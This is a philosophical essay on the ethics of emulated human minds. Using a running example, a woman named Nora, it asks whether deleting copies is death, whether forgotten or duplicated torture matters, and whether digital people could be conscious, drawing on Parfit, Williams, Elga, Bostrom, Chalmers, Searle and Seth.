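| View | One hour | One year | Thirty years | One hour, then Nora and all backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity follows the hardware | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1,001 deaths |
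| Continuity that must not branch | Nora ends at nine, and 1,000 of her 1,001 successors die at ten | The same, a year later | The same, thirty years later | All 1,001 successors die |
| Parfit | 1,000 lost hours | Something between amnesia and death | Close to 1,000 deaths | Each loses about what anyone loses by dying |
| Branching identity | 1,000 very short branches end | 1,000 people who have begun to grow apart from Nora | 1,000 deaths | Every branch ends, so Nora dies too |
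| A person is like a book | Almost nothing | 1,000 revised editions | 1,000 largely rewritten books | The last copies of the book |
| Each copy is a new person | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths | 1,001 deaths |

After a year, a copy might have learned Portuguese, made friends among the other copies and changed her mind about her marriage. Nora can't carry on with any of this because she doesn't know about it. After thirty years the copy is seventy, and has spent nearly half her life apart from Nora. Telling her that Nora will live on would be like telling a dying woman that the sister she grew up with is in good health, which may make her very glad but won't keep her alive.

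There is no particular day on which a copy stops being replaceable. Hayworth says there is no real answer to when two copies become separate individuals, and Parfit thought that whether a future person will be you is sometimes an "empty question". Wiley and Koene suggest that identity can be partial. On this view, a man of thirty shares more of his identity with himself at twenty than with himself at ten, and at eighty he may share none with the child he was, although he has survived throughout.

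If the loss grows gradually, we can often do without a sharp line. On Parfit's view, losing an hour of experience is minor and losing thirty years is enormous, just as forgetting an evening is less serious than forgetting a marriage. A law against killing copies would still need a line, which would have to be partly arbitrary, like the age of adulthood. It would make sense to draw it early, because a line drawn too early wastes some computing power, whereas one drawn too late allows operators to kill someone.

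Erasing Nora changes what her copies lost, even if they were destroyed before her. If they died at 10 a.m. believing that she had fifty years ahead of her, and the operator erased her and every backup at noon, then the future that was supposed to stand in for theirs lasted only two hours. Only those who think each copy was a separate person all along can say that Nora's death makes no difference to what the copies lost.

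### Partial death or property damage?

In an example of partial death that Sandberg gave Live Science, an emulation takes a risk, dies, and restarts from a backup, losing the memories she formed after it was made. This seems less bad than ordinary death because someone with her character and nearly all her memories wakes up. But this emulation chose the risk herself, while Nora's operator may not have asked Nora or anyone else.

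Hanson expects such endings to be routine, and has remarked that "when life is cheap, death is cheap as well." In *The Age of Em* he describes "spurs", copies who are made for a short task and then end or retire. He has compared ending to going to a party that you won't remember the next day, which few people regard as a kind of death.

Comparing the end of a spur (a copy made for a short task) to a drinker's blackout is fair as far as memory goes, but the drinker is still alive afterwards and the spur isn't. Spurs might be calm about this, but, as with the wish to live, we could learn little from their calmness if firms had selected them for it.

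The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar view in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), which explores whether quantum physics might make it impossible to copy a human brain perfectly. If so, he worries, people could treat emulations as mere machines and murder them. He replies that he opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Such destruction is worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. He concludes that erasing the last copy of an emulation should count as murder, but that deleting one when others exist is "at worst like property damage".

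A court could apply this principle without deciding whether emulations are conscious. It also gives a sensible answer to one of Aaronson's own puzzles, about a mountaineer who comes home safely and destroys the backups she made before she left. He asks whether this is murder, suicide or neither. "Neither" seems right if the backups have never run, because she still has everything they contained.

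But a backup made before a copy's life began can't restore who she has become since. By Aaronson's test, deleting a copy who has lived apart from Nora for thirty years is much closer to murder than to property damage. He is mainly concerned with what society loses when a unique store of experience disappears, though the copy might reasonably care more about what she loses herself.

His rule has a strange result when several people act at once. Suppose 1,001 operators each hold one copy of Nora, and each deletes it at ten o'clock, believing that the other copies are safe. Each operator seems to have only damaged property, yet Nora is gone for good. If they delete the copies one after another, only the last operator is a murderer, although his copy was no different from the rest. At least, someone who relies on a backup to justify a deletion should have to check that it exists, that it works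 and that somebody will run it.

### Can deletion be a mercy?

Bradley and Saad judge deletion much more severely. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that OpenMind creates and destroys many distinct persons while training Emma. They allow that a person might survive having her memory erased, or even dividing in two. But the company routinely deletes whole copies of Emma, leaving nothing of the person. Common-sense morality treats that as a serious wrong unless there is a special excuse. In a footnote, they add that if Emma were otherwise well treated, death could be much worse for her than for a human, because she might have lived indefinitely.

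OpenMind might plead self-defence, since an emulation with the wrong aims could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that many of the Emmas it destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone. They compare destroying the more capable ones to assassinating innocent scientists because they might one day misuse what they know. If an Emma was more dangerous than a scientist, they add, the company had made her that way knowing the risk.

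Aaronson could agree with much of this. If the company has altered an Emma's mind without backing up the result, deleting her destroys something nobody can restore. The case is harder when Emma splits a problem into parts and gives each part to a copy who exists just long enough to report the answer. Like Nora's copies, these workers leave something behind, because the Emma they came from carries on.

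Even then, a copy's own wishes should count. Suppose one of Nora's copies reaches ten o'clock and asks to go on living. At breakfast Nora agreed to the deletions, and the copy remembers agreeing. But a patient who has signed a consent form can still change his mind on the way to the operating theatre. The copy understands what is about to happen and doesn't want it, which is a strong reason for the operator to stop, even if Parfit is right that the copy has little to lose.

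Bradley and Saad find one defence most promising, which is that OpenMind treated the Emmas so badly in other ways that destruction was the lesser misfortune. This could be true. If an operator is going to torture a copy for a century unless he deletes her tonight, she is probably better off deleted.

This defence can't excuse the torture, however, because it works only if the torture would otherwise have gone ahead. If a man set fire to a house and then shot a woman trapped upstairs to spare her from burning, the shot may have been the kindest thing he could then do. But no court would accept it as a defence to arson, and he would still be to blame for her death. The operator's position is worse, because someone able to delete his victim is also able to stop hurting her.

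The defence is better suited to somebody who didn't cause the harm. A rescuer might reach a captive's computer minutes before her captor returns, with no time to take the file away. A technician might be looking after a patient whose flawed scan has left her in untreatable agony. In either case, deletion may be an act of mercy. The technician could suspend the patient instead, but if the rescuer suspended the captive, the captor would start her again.

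### An hour at a time

So far Nora has been in her garden, ready to carry on with whatever her copies leave unfinished. Now suppose the original Nora no longer exists and only her stored mind remains. Every morning the operator starts her from that same stored mind, has her translate for an hour, and deletes her. After 1,000 mornings she has lived for 1,000 hours, the same total as before.

In six uninterrupted weeks, one copy could translate a short novel, get to know a neighbour or get over a quarrel. A thousand copies that each run for an hour have about the same total time, but each could only begin the translation. While Nora was in the garden, she could satisfy most of her copies' "categorical desires", as Williams called them. Without her, nobody will finish the book or see how her daughter turns out.

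A hedonist might see no great loss in this if every hour is pleasant, and could add that Nora never tires of the view from her window. Someone who thinks achievement and friendship matter in themselves would see a greater loss, because repetition rules out nearly everything that takes longer than an hour, however many hours there are.

The closest human case may be Clive Wearing, whom Hayworth discusses. Brain damage left him unable to form new memories of events. He would write in his notebook that this was the first moment he had been alive, then cross it out a few minutes later and write it again. Yet he seemed perfectly normal while playing the piano or making small talk, so a life without lasting projects can still contain good things. But Wearing also had a wife who remembered their life together and could tell him about it, while the only person who remembers yesterday's Nora is her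 operator.

Much also depends on whether Nora knows what will happen at ten. If she does, she may spend the hour in dread, or trying to get a message to her daughter. Because she starts afresh each morning, the dread can't build up, but she also can't get used to it, as some people with a terminal illness do over several months. The operator could spare her the dread by not telling her, but he would then be hiding the most important fact about her life.

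He might instead try to reassure her with a lottery. Each morning he makes 999 copies of her, and at ten he keeps one of the 1,000 Noras at random and deletes the rest. After a month, the survivor remembers winning thirty lotteries and might well stop being afraid. But whoever is left will remember winning whether or not deletion killed the other 999, so her confidence is no evidence that it didn't.

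## Whose suffering is it when memories are erased or copies are identical?

Suppose an operator who can copy Nora threatens to torture a copy of her all day tomorrow. Should she be afraid for herself, or only sorry for somebody else?

### A threat to a copy

If the copy has been running on another machine since last year, Nora is like a woman whose twin has been kidnapped. She has good reason to be horrified and perhaps to pay a ransom, but she won't feel the copy's pain.

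That assumes she knows she isn't the copy. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain, Dr Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It has put a duplicate of him in a replica of his base, where the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences. The force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. If Dr Evil thinks this is only the duplicate's problem, the duplicate is thinking the same thing. Elga concludes that Dr Evil should consider it equally likely that he is the duplicate or the original, and should surrender.

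The argument for equal odds uses a simpler case. While Al is asleep, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and duplicate him however it lands. When he wakes, he would learn nothing about the coin by finding out that he is Al, so "tails and I'm Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and I'm Al". In a second version, the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. According to Elga, whoever wakes has still learned nothing about the coin, so "tails and I'm the duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and I'm Al". The two tails possibilities must therefore be equally likely, and similar reasoning shows that the two heads possibilities are too.

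Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea whether you are the duplicate is different from knowing that the odds are even. This is a fair objection to assigning an exact probability, but Nora doesn't need one to be frightened. If the operator has sent the same threat to 1,000 copies in 1,000 identical gardens, she would need a very good reason to feel sure that hers is the original.

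Suppose the operator has not made the copy yet. Tonight he will pause Nora and copy her, and one woman will wake in the garden and the other in a cell. If Parfit is right about what matters in survival, Nora should dread the cell much as she would dread waking there herself, though she can also look forward to the garden. If each copy is a new person from her first moment, Nora only has reason to pity the woman who will wake in the cell.

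Some people would say she has an even chance of waking in either place. In *Back to the Future*, Turchin uses this reasoning to propose a rescue for torture victims whom nobody can reach. A benevolent AI would create 1,000 copies of the victim as she would be a moment later, except that their pain has stopped. She could then expect about a 99.9% chance of relief in her next moment. Turchin states the assumptions this needs, including that someone's next moment can be anywhere, with no causal link to the present one. But in his description the torturer then creates the next moment of agony anyway, and the AI has to start again. The AI has added a thousand women who remember the pain and now feel better, but the woman in the cell is still in pain.

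### Fear that survives forgetting

The operator might try to calm Nora by promising to erase her memories before he tortures her. Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, explains why this wouldn't help. He imagines that somebody will torture a man, A, after one of six procedures, and that A knows about it beforehand:

1. An operation gives A total amnesia.
2. It also changes his character.
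3. It changes his character and gives him false memories of a life that nobody led.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. The surgeons copy them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. The surgeons also put A's character and memories into B.

A plainly has reason to fear the torture in the first case, since people can lose their memories in an accident and wake in agony. Williams finds no later case in which A should stop fearing it. The sixth case differs from the fifth only in what happens to someone else.

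Yet many people would describe the sixth case as A and B exchanging bodies. Williams first presents it that way, and asks A and B to choose which of the two resulting people will get $100,000 and which will be tortured. If A selfishly chooses to give the money to the person in B's old body, that person will remember making the choice and congratulate himself on it. Described this way, A seems to go where his memories go and to have nothing to fear from what happens to his old body. Williams finds both descriptions convincing and is "not in the least clear" which choice would be wise.

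People can still fear torture that will come after their memories are erased, because physical pain depends so little on what the victim remembers or believes. Someone who is terrified of heights needn't worry about waking on a mountain if a doctor will cure her of the terror first, but no similar change of character would make torture painless. Williams somewhat overstates this, because attention and expectation do affect how much a pain hurts, but a victim who has forgotten her name can still be in agony.

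One might reply that there is no fact about whether the victim will be A. Williams thinks A could do nothing with that information. If A knew that one of five people would be hurt, he could hope it would be someone else, because it would turn out to be a particular one of them. But if nothing could ever settle whether the victim was him, he wouldn't know what to hope for, and he couldn't prepare himself for a pain that was neither his nor somebody else's.

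All six cases follow one body through the changes, but a digital person has no such body. The operator could edit Nora while she runs, or stop her, edit the file and start it on another machine. She would go through the same states in the same order either way, so it is hard to see why she should fear the torture only if he edits her while she runs. It is also hard to see why her fear should vanish if he leaves another Nora running in the garden, since that changes nothing in the cell. I think this gives her some reason to fear for a copy he will make tonight, because that woman's life will continue directly from hers, but no such reason to fear for a copy who split from her a year ago.

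### Three hundred and sixty-five first days

Now suppose the operator tortures Nora herself from breakfast until midnight, then restores her to the state she was in at breakfast. He does this 365 times and lets her go. She has been through a year of torture, but as far as she knows it is still the first morning.

If he has told Nora the plan, her lack of bad memories won't reassure her. Elga describes a man, O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the boot of his car, knowing that he will wake at one o'clock, forget it, and wake again at two. When he wakes, he can't tell which time it is, because either way he remembers no earlier waking. Nora is in the same position every morning, but with 365 possible days instead of two possible times. If she treats the days as equally likely, she should expect 182 days of torture behind her and another 182 after today.

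Suppose again that a year of torture scores −100 and a good year +1. Nora had forty good years before the torture and will have fifty afterwards. If the year of torture counts towards how well her life goes, her total is 90 − 100 = −10. By that sum, her life as a whole wasn't worth living, though on her deathbed she might sincerely call it happy.

Counting only what becomes part of a person's own story of her life would avoid this odd result, but it would also imply that it isn't bad for a man with severe dementia if a nurse hurts him every morning, as long as he forgets it by lunch. Hardly anyone would accept that. It seems better to admit that people can be mistaken about how well their lives have gone.

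People also feel differently about pain once it is over. Parfit imagines waking in hospital, unsure whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Both are extremely painful, and the doctors make patients forget them afterwards. He would much rather learn that he had the ten-hour operation yesterday. Most of us would agree, so Nora might reasonably be relieved to hear on her release that the year was over. But relief that a pain is over is no evidence that it never mattered. Forgetting doesn't make the operation harmless either, since Parfit still dreads the hour to come although he knows he will forget it.

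We can test whether forgotten pain matters by offering Nora a choice in advance between a week of torture she will remember and a year of torture she will forget. Memories of torture can ruin decades, so the year isn't obviously worse. But if forgotten pain didn't matter at all, she should choose the year without hesitating, and should prefer it even to a toothache she would remember.

Some would say that Nora did not have the bad year, because a rollback ends one person and starts another. On this view, the woman the operator releases has never been in pain, and her life is as good as she thinks it is. There was just as much suffering, but it belonged to 365 other women, who each spent their last day being tortured and had none of the good years that followed.

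### Surgery that nobody remembers

Doctors face a milder version of this problem. A patient having a broken bone set under conscious sedation may wince or cry out, then be unable to remember it shortly afterwards. Salis and Brenna (2022) ask in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics* why anaesthetists should give painkillers if a drug can prevent all memory of an operation. Painkillers have risks, including slowed breathing and dependence.

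Salis and Brenna give several medical reasons for relieving pain even when the patient will forget it. Untreated pain raises blood pressure and stress hormones whether or not the patient remembers it, and can lead to infection, slow healing and chronic pain. Also, no available drug blocks memory perfectly. Midazolam, a common sedative, stops people consciously remembering a procedure but may leave traces that affect how they feel and behave. Salis and Brenna know of nowhere that doctors block memory without giving any pain relief, and they think doctors are right not to.

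None of these medical reasons would apply to a digital patient. A rollback restores her simulated body along with her brain, so it would remove the stress hormones and hidden traces as well as the memory. If aftereffects were the only reason to relieve pain, it would be acceptable for a surgeon to operate on her while she was awake and in pain, then roll her back afterwards. Most people would think this monstrous, so they must also care about the pain itself.

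A doctor commenting on a column in MJA InSight reported that most patients facing procedures such as a colonoscopy want to remember nothing about it. The doctor could recall only one who argued that the experience would still be terrible even if forgotten. But the others were facing a fairly brief procedure with a drug that would also calm them. On AskPhilosophers, a philosopher asks whether you would accept an hour of extreme agony for $10,000 if the torturer then made you forget it. Anyone who hesitates is treating the forgotten pain as real, and anyone who accepts may be too, since it would be odd to need $10,000 for something that didn't matter.

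Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture* recommends telling patients about such pain before sedation and letting them judge for themselves. That is sensible for surgery, where the patient gets something in return. Forgetting can also be a benefit, but erasing a memory without permission raises a separate concern. McCredie (2014) discusses a doctor who had a very distressed patient's memory removed with a drug, without consent. This may have been kind, but the doctor himself felt something was wrong about it. An anaesthetist whom the column's editor consulted doubted that such drugs can erase a memory that has already formed. An operator could erase Nora's memory by restoring her, and after her last day of torture that might be the kindest thing left for him to do. It would spare her the nightmares, but she would still have suffered that day.

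### A hundred identical days

The operator could also torture 100 copies of Nora at once. If he starts them from the same state in identical simulated cells, treats them identically and allows no random differences, the 100 computers will go through the same steps all day. Would that be 100 days of agony or one?

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, defends the first answer, which he calls Duplication. The second, which he calls Unification, is that the copies share a single experience. This is a separate question from whether they are one person, because one person might have the same experience twice. He gives four main arguments:

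- If Unification were true, there would be no moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain, since the copy would add no pain. It is hard to believe that torturing someone becomes harmless if an identical brain is already suffering elsewhere.
- The universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody can ever cause any new pain or pleasure.
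- We would also struggle to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some observers misread the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. We can trust our own reading because far more observers get it right than wrong, but Unification counts identical readings only once.
- Your brain might suddenly begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it had entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, then stop two minutes later.

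A mailing-list contributor who signs himself Bruno dismissed the argument about ethics in an infinite universe as "wishful thinking". We can't establish how many experiences exist by pointing out that one answer would be bad for ethics. Bostrom has a partial defence, because he thinks the claim gets some of its meaning from what it implies about how we should act. His last argument isn't quite fair to Unification, because a supporter can say that your brain now shares an experience with another brain without saying that it stops producing experience at 10:34.

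Arnold Zuboff was the main defender of Unification that Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same signals. Surgeons swap small parts between the brains, one at a time, until all the matter has changed ends. If you began at one end, you finish at the other, yet you never moved at any point. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there can be two identical experiences throughout, whichever brain we say has moved.

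Another argument for Unification assumes that experience depends only on how a system processes information. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that if this is true, it may not matter how many machines do the processing. He adds that one computer could count as several if we imagine splitting each of its wires lengthwise, so it is hard to say what counts as a single run.

Bostrom had used the same wires to argue for the opposite view. An imaginary line down the middle of a wire makes no difference, but insulation does, because each half can then respond separately if something blocks the other. Once the operator has insulated every part this way, he has two computers and, on Bostrom's view, two experiences. If the insulation leaks, there could be a number between one and two, such as 1.78 experiences. Bostrom means only that there can be more or less of a pain without any change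 in how it feels, just as there is less of it when one person has it than when two do.

The dispute also affects the rollback loop, because if the operator repeats exactly the same day, Nora's 365 days are identical copies run one after another instead of side by side.

| What the operator does | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| Tortures 100 copies in exactly the same way | 100 days of pain | 1 day |
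| Tortures 100 copies in different ways | 100 days | 100 days |
| Repeats exactly the same day 365 times | 365 days | 1 day, if runs at different times also share an experience |
| Varies the torture on each of 365 days | 365 days | 365 days |

Someone unsure which of the two views is right should still take the larger number seriously. If she gives each a 50% chance, the expected amount of pain in the first row is 50.5 days. Even if she is 90% confident in Unification, it is almost 11 days.

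### Do repeated lives count for less?

Even if each copy of a person has her own experience, the repeated lives might matter less. Kent imagines Alice, a terminally ill woman of 21 whose brain we can scan before she dies. We could run the same good life for her *N* times, or run *N* different people once each. If we value each life separately and add up the values, the two options are equally good, and copying Alice is probably cheaper. But Kent still feels that a billion identical Alices would be less good to create than a billion different people. He calls this replication inferiority. A stronger view, replication futility, is that running Alice's life again adds no value at all.

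Parfit seems to lean towards futility. He considers dividing into two people and notes that this would double the years he had left to live, but judges it only about as good as ordinary survival. Kent is surprised that Parfit never explains why the extra years count for so little. Kent himself would be at most mildly grateful if someone who had promised him an extra year of life also promised to repeat that year exactly.

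Kent is discussing good lives, and his reasons for inferiority don't apply well to torture. A universe with a billion Alices may be less interesting, but people don't object to torture on those grounds. He also suggests that it might be unfair to give Alice *N* lives while others get none. By the same concern for fairness, putting every day of torture on Nora would be worse than spreading the days among 100 people.

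Running identical copies could also be futile, because if they share one experience, 99 of 100 runs add no pain. But Kent raises a difficulty about runs that differ slightly, such as when one copy briefly sees a spot of red in a slightly different shade. Such a small difference shouldn't change the value of a life very much, so if identical runs add nothing, nearly identical ones should add almost nothing. An operator could then torture 100 women, each with a differently coloured speck on her cell wall, and claim to have done barely more harm than if he had tortured one.

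I think we should reason in the other direction, starting with the 100 women. They plainly suffer about 100 times as much as one does, and painting all the specks the same colour can't remove nearly all of that suffering. Someone who is certain of Unification could insist that the total drops suddenly when the colours match, but would have to explain why a speck of paint matters so much. Kent doesn't claim to have settled the question, and says he knows of nobody else who claims to have a fully satisfactory answer.

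### Does playing back a recording hurt anyone?

To save computing time, the operator might run the torture once, store every step and replay it. The LessWrong post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* describes five cases:

- A: Someone kidnaps John Smith, tortures him and restores him to his earlier state.
- B: A computer repeatedly simulates ten seconds of his brain under torture.
- C: A computer loads the stored steps of that simulation into memory, one after another.
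- D: It does the same with an encrypted recording, after somebody has lost the key.
- E: The encryption uses a random key as long as the recording itself, so the computer is in effect writing random bytes.

The first case is clearly wrong and the last seems harmless, but each differs only slightly from the one before. Several readers think the change from wrong to harmless comes between B and C, because John suffered when the computer first worked out the steps, and loading them again adds no suffering. This seems right to me, because in a simulation each state of his brain produces the next, whereas a replay just loads each state from the disk.

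One reader mentions an argument against this answer. A simulation differs from a recording partly in what it would have done if something else had happened. If that difference matters, then code that never runs could affect what John feels, which is strange. Other readers ask about lookup tables, which store answers so that a computer needn't recompute them. A single table for John's whole brain looks much like a recording, while a separate table for each neuron looks more like an ordinary simulation, and nobody can say where between them his pain would begin.

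The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the problem harder in *A Simulacrum of Revenge*. A djinn wants to make a man suffer repeatedly by simulating him down to the last quantum state. It then finds a mathematical shortcut for calculating his state at any moment without calculating the moments in between. With the simulation reduced to a page of mathematics, the djinn no longer knows where the suffering is. It can't tell whether the man suffers a tenth as much if it calculates only a tenth of the steps, or whether he has suffered at all if it calculates a single moment in which he remembers suffering.

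These puzzles matter less for Nora than they might seem to. The operator has to simulate her torture at least once to record it, so she suffers at least that much. Recording it might well also cost more than simulating her again. By the LessWrong post's estimate, storing one byte for each of the brain's 120 trillion synapses every millisecond would take 120 petabytes a second, or more than a million one-terabyte drives for ten seconds of pain.

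### While it lasts

Suppose that at three in the afternoon on the two-hundredth day, the operator tells Nora that he will erase the whole day at midnight and that 99 other women are going through exactly the same thing. Even if she believes him, she has no less pain to get through. The later erasure can't change what she feels now, and nothing that happens on the other 99 machines affects her. According to Unification, all 100 women share one agony, but it is as severe as it would be if Nora were alone. The operator could relieve her pain this afternoon by stopping or by giving her a painkiller, but not by restoring her tonight.

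## What if digital people feel nothing?

We have assumed so far that torturing Nora would be terrible because it would hurt her, but she might feel nothing. A computer might simulate every step of her agony and play her screams over a loudspeaker without anybody being in pain.

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience *qualia*. They include the way red looks and the way a toothache feels, as opposed to the wavelength of the light or the decay in the tooth. Would a digital person have qualia?

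Asking Nora whether she feels pain won't settle the question, because an accurate emulation reproduces whatever makes a person say "that hurts". She will say it when her simulated hand touches a simulated stove, whether or not she feels anything. Even humans can react to harm without feeling it. If you prick the foot of someone with a severed spinal cord, the leg may jerk away although the person feels nothing. But that reflex is far simpler than a long complaint about a headache, so it doesn't show that everything a brain does could happen without feeling.

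Nora's report of pain is still better evidence than a chatbot's, because it would result from what was happening in her simulated brain. The dispute is about whether those events are enough for pain when they happen in a computer.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind's experiences depend on how it is organised and not on the material it runs on. Bostrom and Shulman accept it and conclude that sufficiently accurate emulations of human brains would be conscious. The best-known argument for it comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. By a brain's organisation he means what parts it has, what states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the others and on signals from outside. His argument runs like this:

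1. Suppose that a silicon brain with exactly the same organisation as yours would feel nothing.
2. Surgeons could turn your brain into that one gradually. They replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal just as the neuron did, then replace its neighbour, and carry on until only chips remain. You behave normally throughout.
3. Your experience must then either vanish suddenly or fade along the way.
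4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron, or even a few molecules inside it, could switch a rich conscious life on and off. No known law of nature has jumps like that.
5. If it faded, there would be somebody halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe talks about the bright red shirts, the noise and his throbbing headache. In fact he sees a dull pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge.
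6. Joe is rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences and has no way to find out. That is very hard to believe.
7. So your experience probably wouldn't fade at all, and the silicon brain would be conscious.

A torture victim halfway through the replacement would be in Joe's position, begging for mercy over something that felt to her like a mild itch.

This leaves open whether a silicon brain would have the *same* experiences as yours. Perhaps it would feel a tickle where you feel pain. Chalmers's second argument, which he considers stronger, addresses this. Suppose you see red where the silicon brain sees blue. You can't get from red to blue in ten steps too small to notice, so if silicon gradually replaced your brain, some step that swapped a tenth of it or less would have to make a noticeable difference. Surgeons could install the silicon version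 of that part in your head as a backup circuit, with a switch. When they flipped the switch, your experience of the apple on your desk would change from red to blue, but you would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals as before. By the same reasoning, an operator could turn agony into a tickle and back while the victim concentrated on it and reported no change.

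A digital person, though, is a program rather than a brain full of chips, and one processor may update thousands of her neurons in turn. Chalmers addresses this case by imagining tiny people in place of the neurons. They gradually take over each other's jobs until one of them does all the work, keeping written records of every neuron's state. He thinks the experience survives if the records still affect each other as the neurons did. This is harder to accept than replacing a neuron with a chip, and some theories of consciousness reject it.

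Chalmers doesn't claim to have proved anything. People with a rare form of blindness insist that they can see, so Joe might be wrong about his experience too, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is damaged and Joe's isn't. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a more serious objection. If the front of your brain receives exactly the same signals after the switch as before, it isn't absurd to suppose that you would miss a real change, because whatever you use to check your experience would have no information about it. It is also odd to trust Joe's reports, which come from a half-silicon brain, when we began by supposing that a fully silicon brain's reports were worthless.

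So the argument makes substrate independence plausible but doesn't prove it. Someone who rejects it has to accept that people could be completely wrong about whether they are in agony, which is hard to believe but not impossible.

### Searle's silent prisoner

John Searle thought that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. In his most famous thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. He gives people outside fluent answers to their questions without understanding either the questions or the answers. In *Can computers think?*, Searle objects that if the program were all that mattered, a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills could have a mind like ours.

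As Chalmers says of similar examples, it sounds just as absurd for a hundred billion neurons to feel pain as it does for beer cans, and the neurons do feel pain. The man in the Chinese room isn't a good test either, because he is only one part of the system, and nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese.

Searle also described how gradual replacement might feel. As the chips go in, you find you are going blind. A doctor holds up a red object and you want to cry out that you can't see it, but you hear your own voice say calmly that it is red. Your conscious experience shrinks to nothing while your outward behavior stays the same.

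Chalmers has a good reply to Searle. Your remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing in your head corresponds to your new horror or your wish to cry out. The same reply answers one fear about digital workers, that an emulation might chat happily about her day while somebody inside her screams. An operator could censor what she says, but anyone who inspected her simulated brain would find what he had blocked. Searle can still maintain that she has no inner life at all.

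### It might depend on the wiring

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies an experience with the pattern of cause and effect inside a physical system. Roughly, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole that can't be split up without losing something. The theory implies that any network with the right physical loops has some consciousness, whether it is made of neurons or silicon, while a network whose signals run only forwards has none.

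On this theory, whether a digital person feels anything depends on the computer's own circuits, not on the brain it simulates. The circuits of a conventional computer have much the same layout whether it is running Nora or a spreadsheet, and the loops in her simulated brain exist only in the program. She would therefore feel nothing, or at least nothing like what she reported. If her operator moved her to special hardware with a physical part for every neuron and physical connections between them, she might begin to feel everything, though she wouldn't notice the difference. A torturer who believed the theory could choose such hardware to try to make her suffering real.

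Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory for this reason. It allows a system to have any amount of consciousness, however little it can think or perceive, and they expect a good theory to help explain why we talk about consciousness. Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that, under the theory, a large enough grid of very simple parts would be more conscious than any human. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Most people would rather give up the theory, but their reaction is no better as evidence than Searle's reaction to beer cans.

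### Does pain need a living body?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious. His fullest account is *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He also made the case for general readers in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won the English-language section of the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition.

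The negative part of Seth's argument is that a simulation of something usually isn't that thing. For example, simulating a storm doesn't make anything inside the computer wet. Someone might answer that the storm would feel wet to a simulated person, but Seth replies that this assumes a simulated person can feel, which is the point in dispute.

He also doubts that surgeons could ever carry out Chalmers's replacements. Neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that drifts through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it in an impractical number of places. Some neurons appear to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals, which ties their signals to their own upkeep. Brains also depend on timing. An operator can pause a program for a week between two steps without changing the result, because only the order of the steps counts, but nobody can pause a living brain like that.

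Seth's positive argument is that feelings help keep a body alive. On his account, the brain constantly guesses at the causes of the signals it receives and corrects the guesses that turn out wrong. Many of those signals come from inside the body, where the guesses serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Moods and emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well that is going. Staying alive also requires each cell to rebuild itself from moment to moment. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and nothing can go well or badly for it. Seth thinks a conscious machine would have to be alive in some sense, though not necessarily carbon-based, and he admits that he may be "wrong altogether".

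Even sympathetic readers dispute the details. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but thinks building it on prediction is probably a mistake. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on the article, goes further and expresses doubt that anyone can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness.

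In replies from June 2026, Klatzmann and Doerig (*What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*) and Schwitzgebel (*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*) ask what biology is supposed to contribute to consciousness. Both divide the view roughly in two. Either living brains can do something computers can't, or computers could do everything brains do and still feel nothing.

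If an emulation lacked some crucial process that brains can carry out and computers can't, it would presumably talk or act strangely, and its makers would know they hadn't finished. Klatzmann and Doerig also doubt that every difference matters. Brains vary continuously and computers work in discrete steps, so a simulation of something as chaotic as a brain will soon drift from the original. Simulated weather drifts too, yet it still produces hurricanes of the right size and shape. Similarly, a simulated Nora could have a slightly different thought on Tuesday from the one the biological Nora would have had, and still be capable of pain.

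Only the other possibility matters for digital people, because it allows a flawless emulation to feel nothing. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that no experiment could support it. Surgeons have placed electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex and produced simple flashes of vision, and they know it worked because the patient said so. Someone who thinks that only living tissue can produce experience would have to wonder whether the patient reported the flashes without seeing them. If a larger implant replaced some vital part of the brain, the patient could insist for fifty years on being conscious, and this sceptic would still have no reason to believe it.

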